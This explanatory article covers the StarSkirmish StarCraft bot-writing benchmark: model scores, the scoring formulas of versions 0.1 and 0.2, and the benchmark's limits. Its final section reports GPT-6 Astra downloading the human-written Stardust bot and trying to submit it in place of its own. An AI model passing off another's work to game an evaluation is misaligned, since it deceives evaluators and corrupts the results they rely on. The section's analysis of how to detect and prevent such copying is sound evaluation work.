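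Astra's bots won only 7% of their games (about 19 of 270) against the three strongest human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. The overall score can hide this weakness because those three opponents account for less than a quarter of the games. A model whose bots never beat any of them could still score up to 77.

The conditions were also easier than in a normal bot tournament. All games were Protoss against Protoss on three two-player maps, so a bot always knew where its opponent started. During the hour, the models could practise against the same 13 bots used in the test, so StarSkirmish does not show how well a model's bot would handle an unfamiliar opponent.

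Practice against the seven strongest opponents was the best predictor of a model's score. Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon began playing them early, while their bots were still losing. These early games may have helped them find faults sooner, or better models may have been more likely to choose hard opponents. Fable 5.1 was an exception, scoring 37 after practising almost entirely against weaker bots.

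Results also varied between attempts by the same model. Gemini's best and worst bots were 18 points apart, compared with nine for Astra and eight for Opus 5.5. Ranking the models by a single bot each would therefore have been unreliable.

### A new meaning for the score

The two versions of StarSkirmish calculate their scores differently. In version 0.1, all 50 bots that the models had written played one another as well as 12 reference bots. McPheeters fitted Elo ratings to all the games and used a model's average rating R to predict its win rate against the reference bots. If G(R) is that predicted win rate, the score was

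100 × [G(R) − G(weakest)] / [G(Stardust) − G(weakest)],

where "weakest" is the rating of the worst demonstration bot. That bot scored 0 and Stardust scored 100. Suppose a model had a predicted win rate of 40%, the weakest bot 10% and Stardust 90%. The model would score 100 × 30 / 80, or 37.5.

Version 0.2 replaces the ratings with each model's win percentage against the fixed list of 13 bots. This is easier to understand, and adding new models no longer affects the old scores, as it could when the ratings included games between the models' bots.

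Readers cannot use the two versions to measure a model's progress, because version 0.2 also added PurpleWave, raised the reasoning setting and replaced a common set of tools with each company's own coding agent. Astra and Opus 5.5 were effectively tied in version 0.1, but Astra was well ahead in version 0.2. That gap may have come from any of these changes, or from differences between one set of five bots and the next.

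No later version appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the 7% result applies to the models and conditions of October 2026. An hour of work is also short compared with the years people have spent improving the competing bots. McPheeters plans versions with much longer working times.

### When a model submits someone else's bot

Between the two versions, GPT-6 Astra tried to replace its own bot with Stardust during a live StarSkirmish contest on 2 October. Astra had been struggling against Claude Opus 5.5's bot and a human-written bot called Pluto, according to *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* (Kicevski, 2026). It downloaded Stardust, although the task was to write a bot. McPheeters restored the earlier code and let Astra continue.

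News coverage described this as cheating. Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) also attributes it to frustration, but the reported facts do not show why the model did it or how it understood the rules.

For the benchmark, the effect on the score matters more than the motive. If nobody had noticed the replacement, Astra would have received credit for a program it did not write. On version 0.1's scale, an exact copy of Stardust would score about 100 however well the model could program. Nobody could have detected the mistake from the match results, because a copied bot wins as often as an original of the same strength.

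The incident happened in a separate live contest after the version 0.1 results came out, so it did not change those scores. Version 0.2 turned off web search and gave the agents no other internet access, so they cannot download a finished bot. A model might still reproduce public code from its training data. The rules also have to distinguish copying from legitimate reuse, since every model receives working demonstration bots and two libraries. Comparing each submission with the code of known bots would help detect copying, especially if a model suddenly began to match Stardust.
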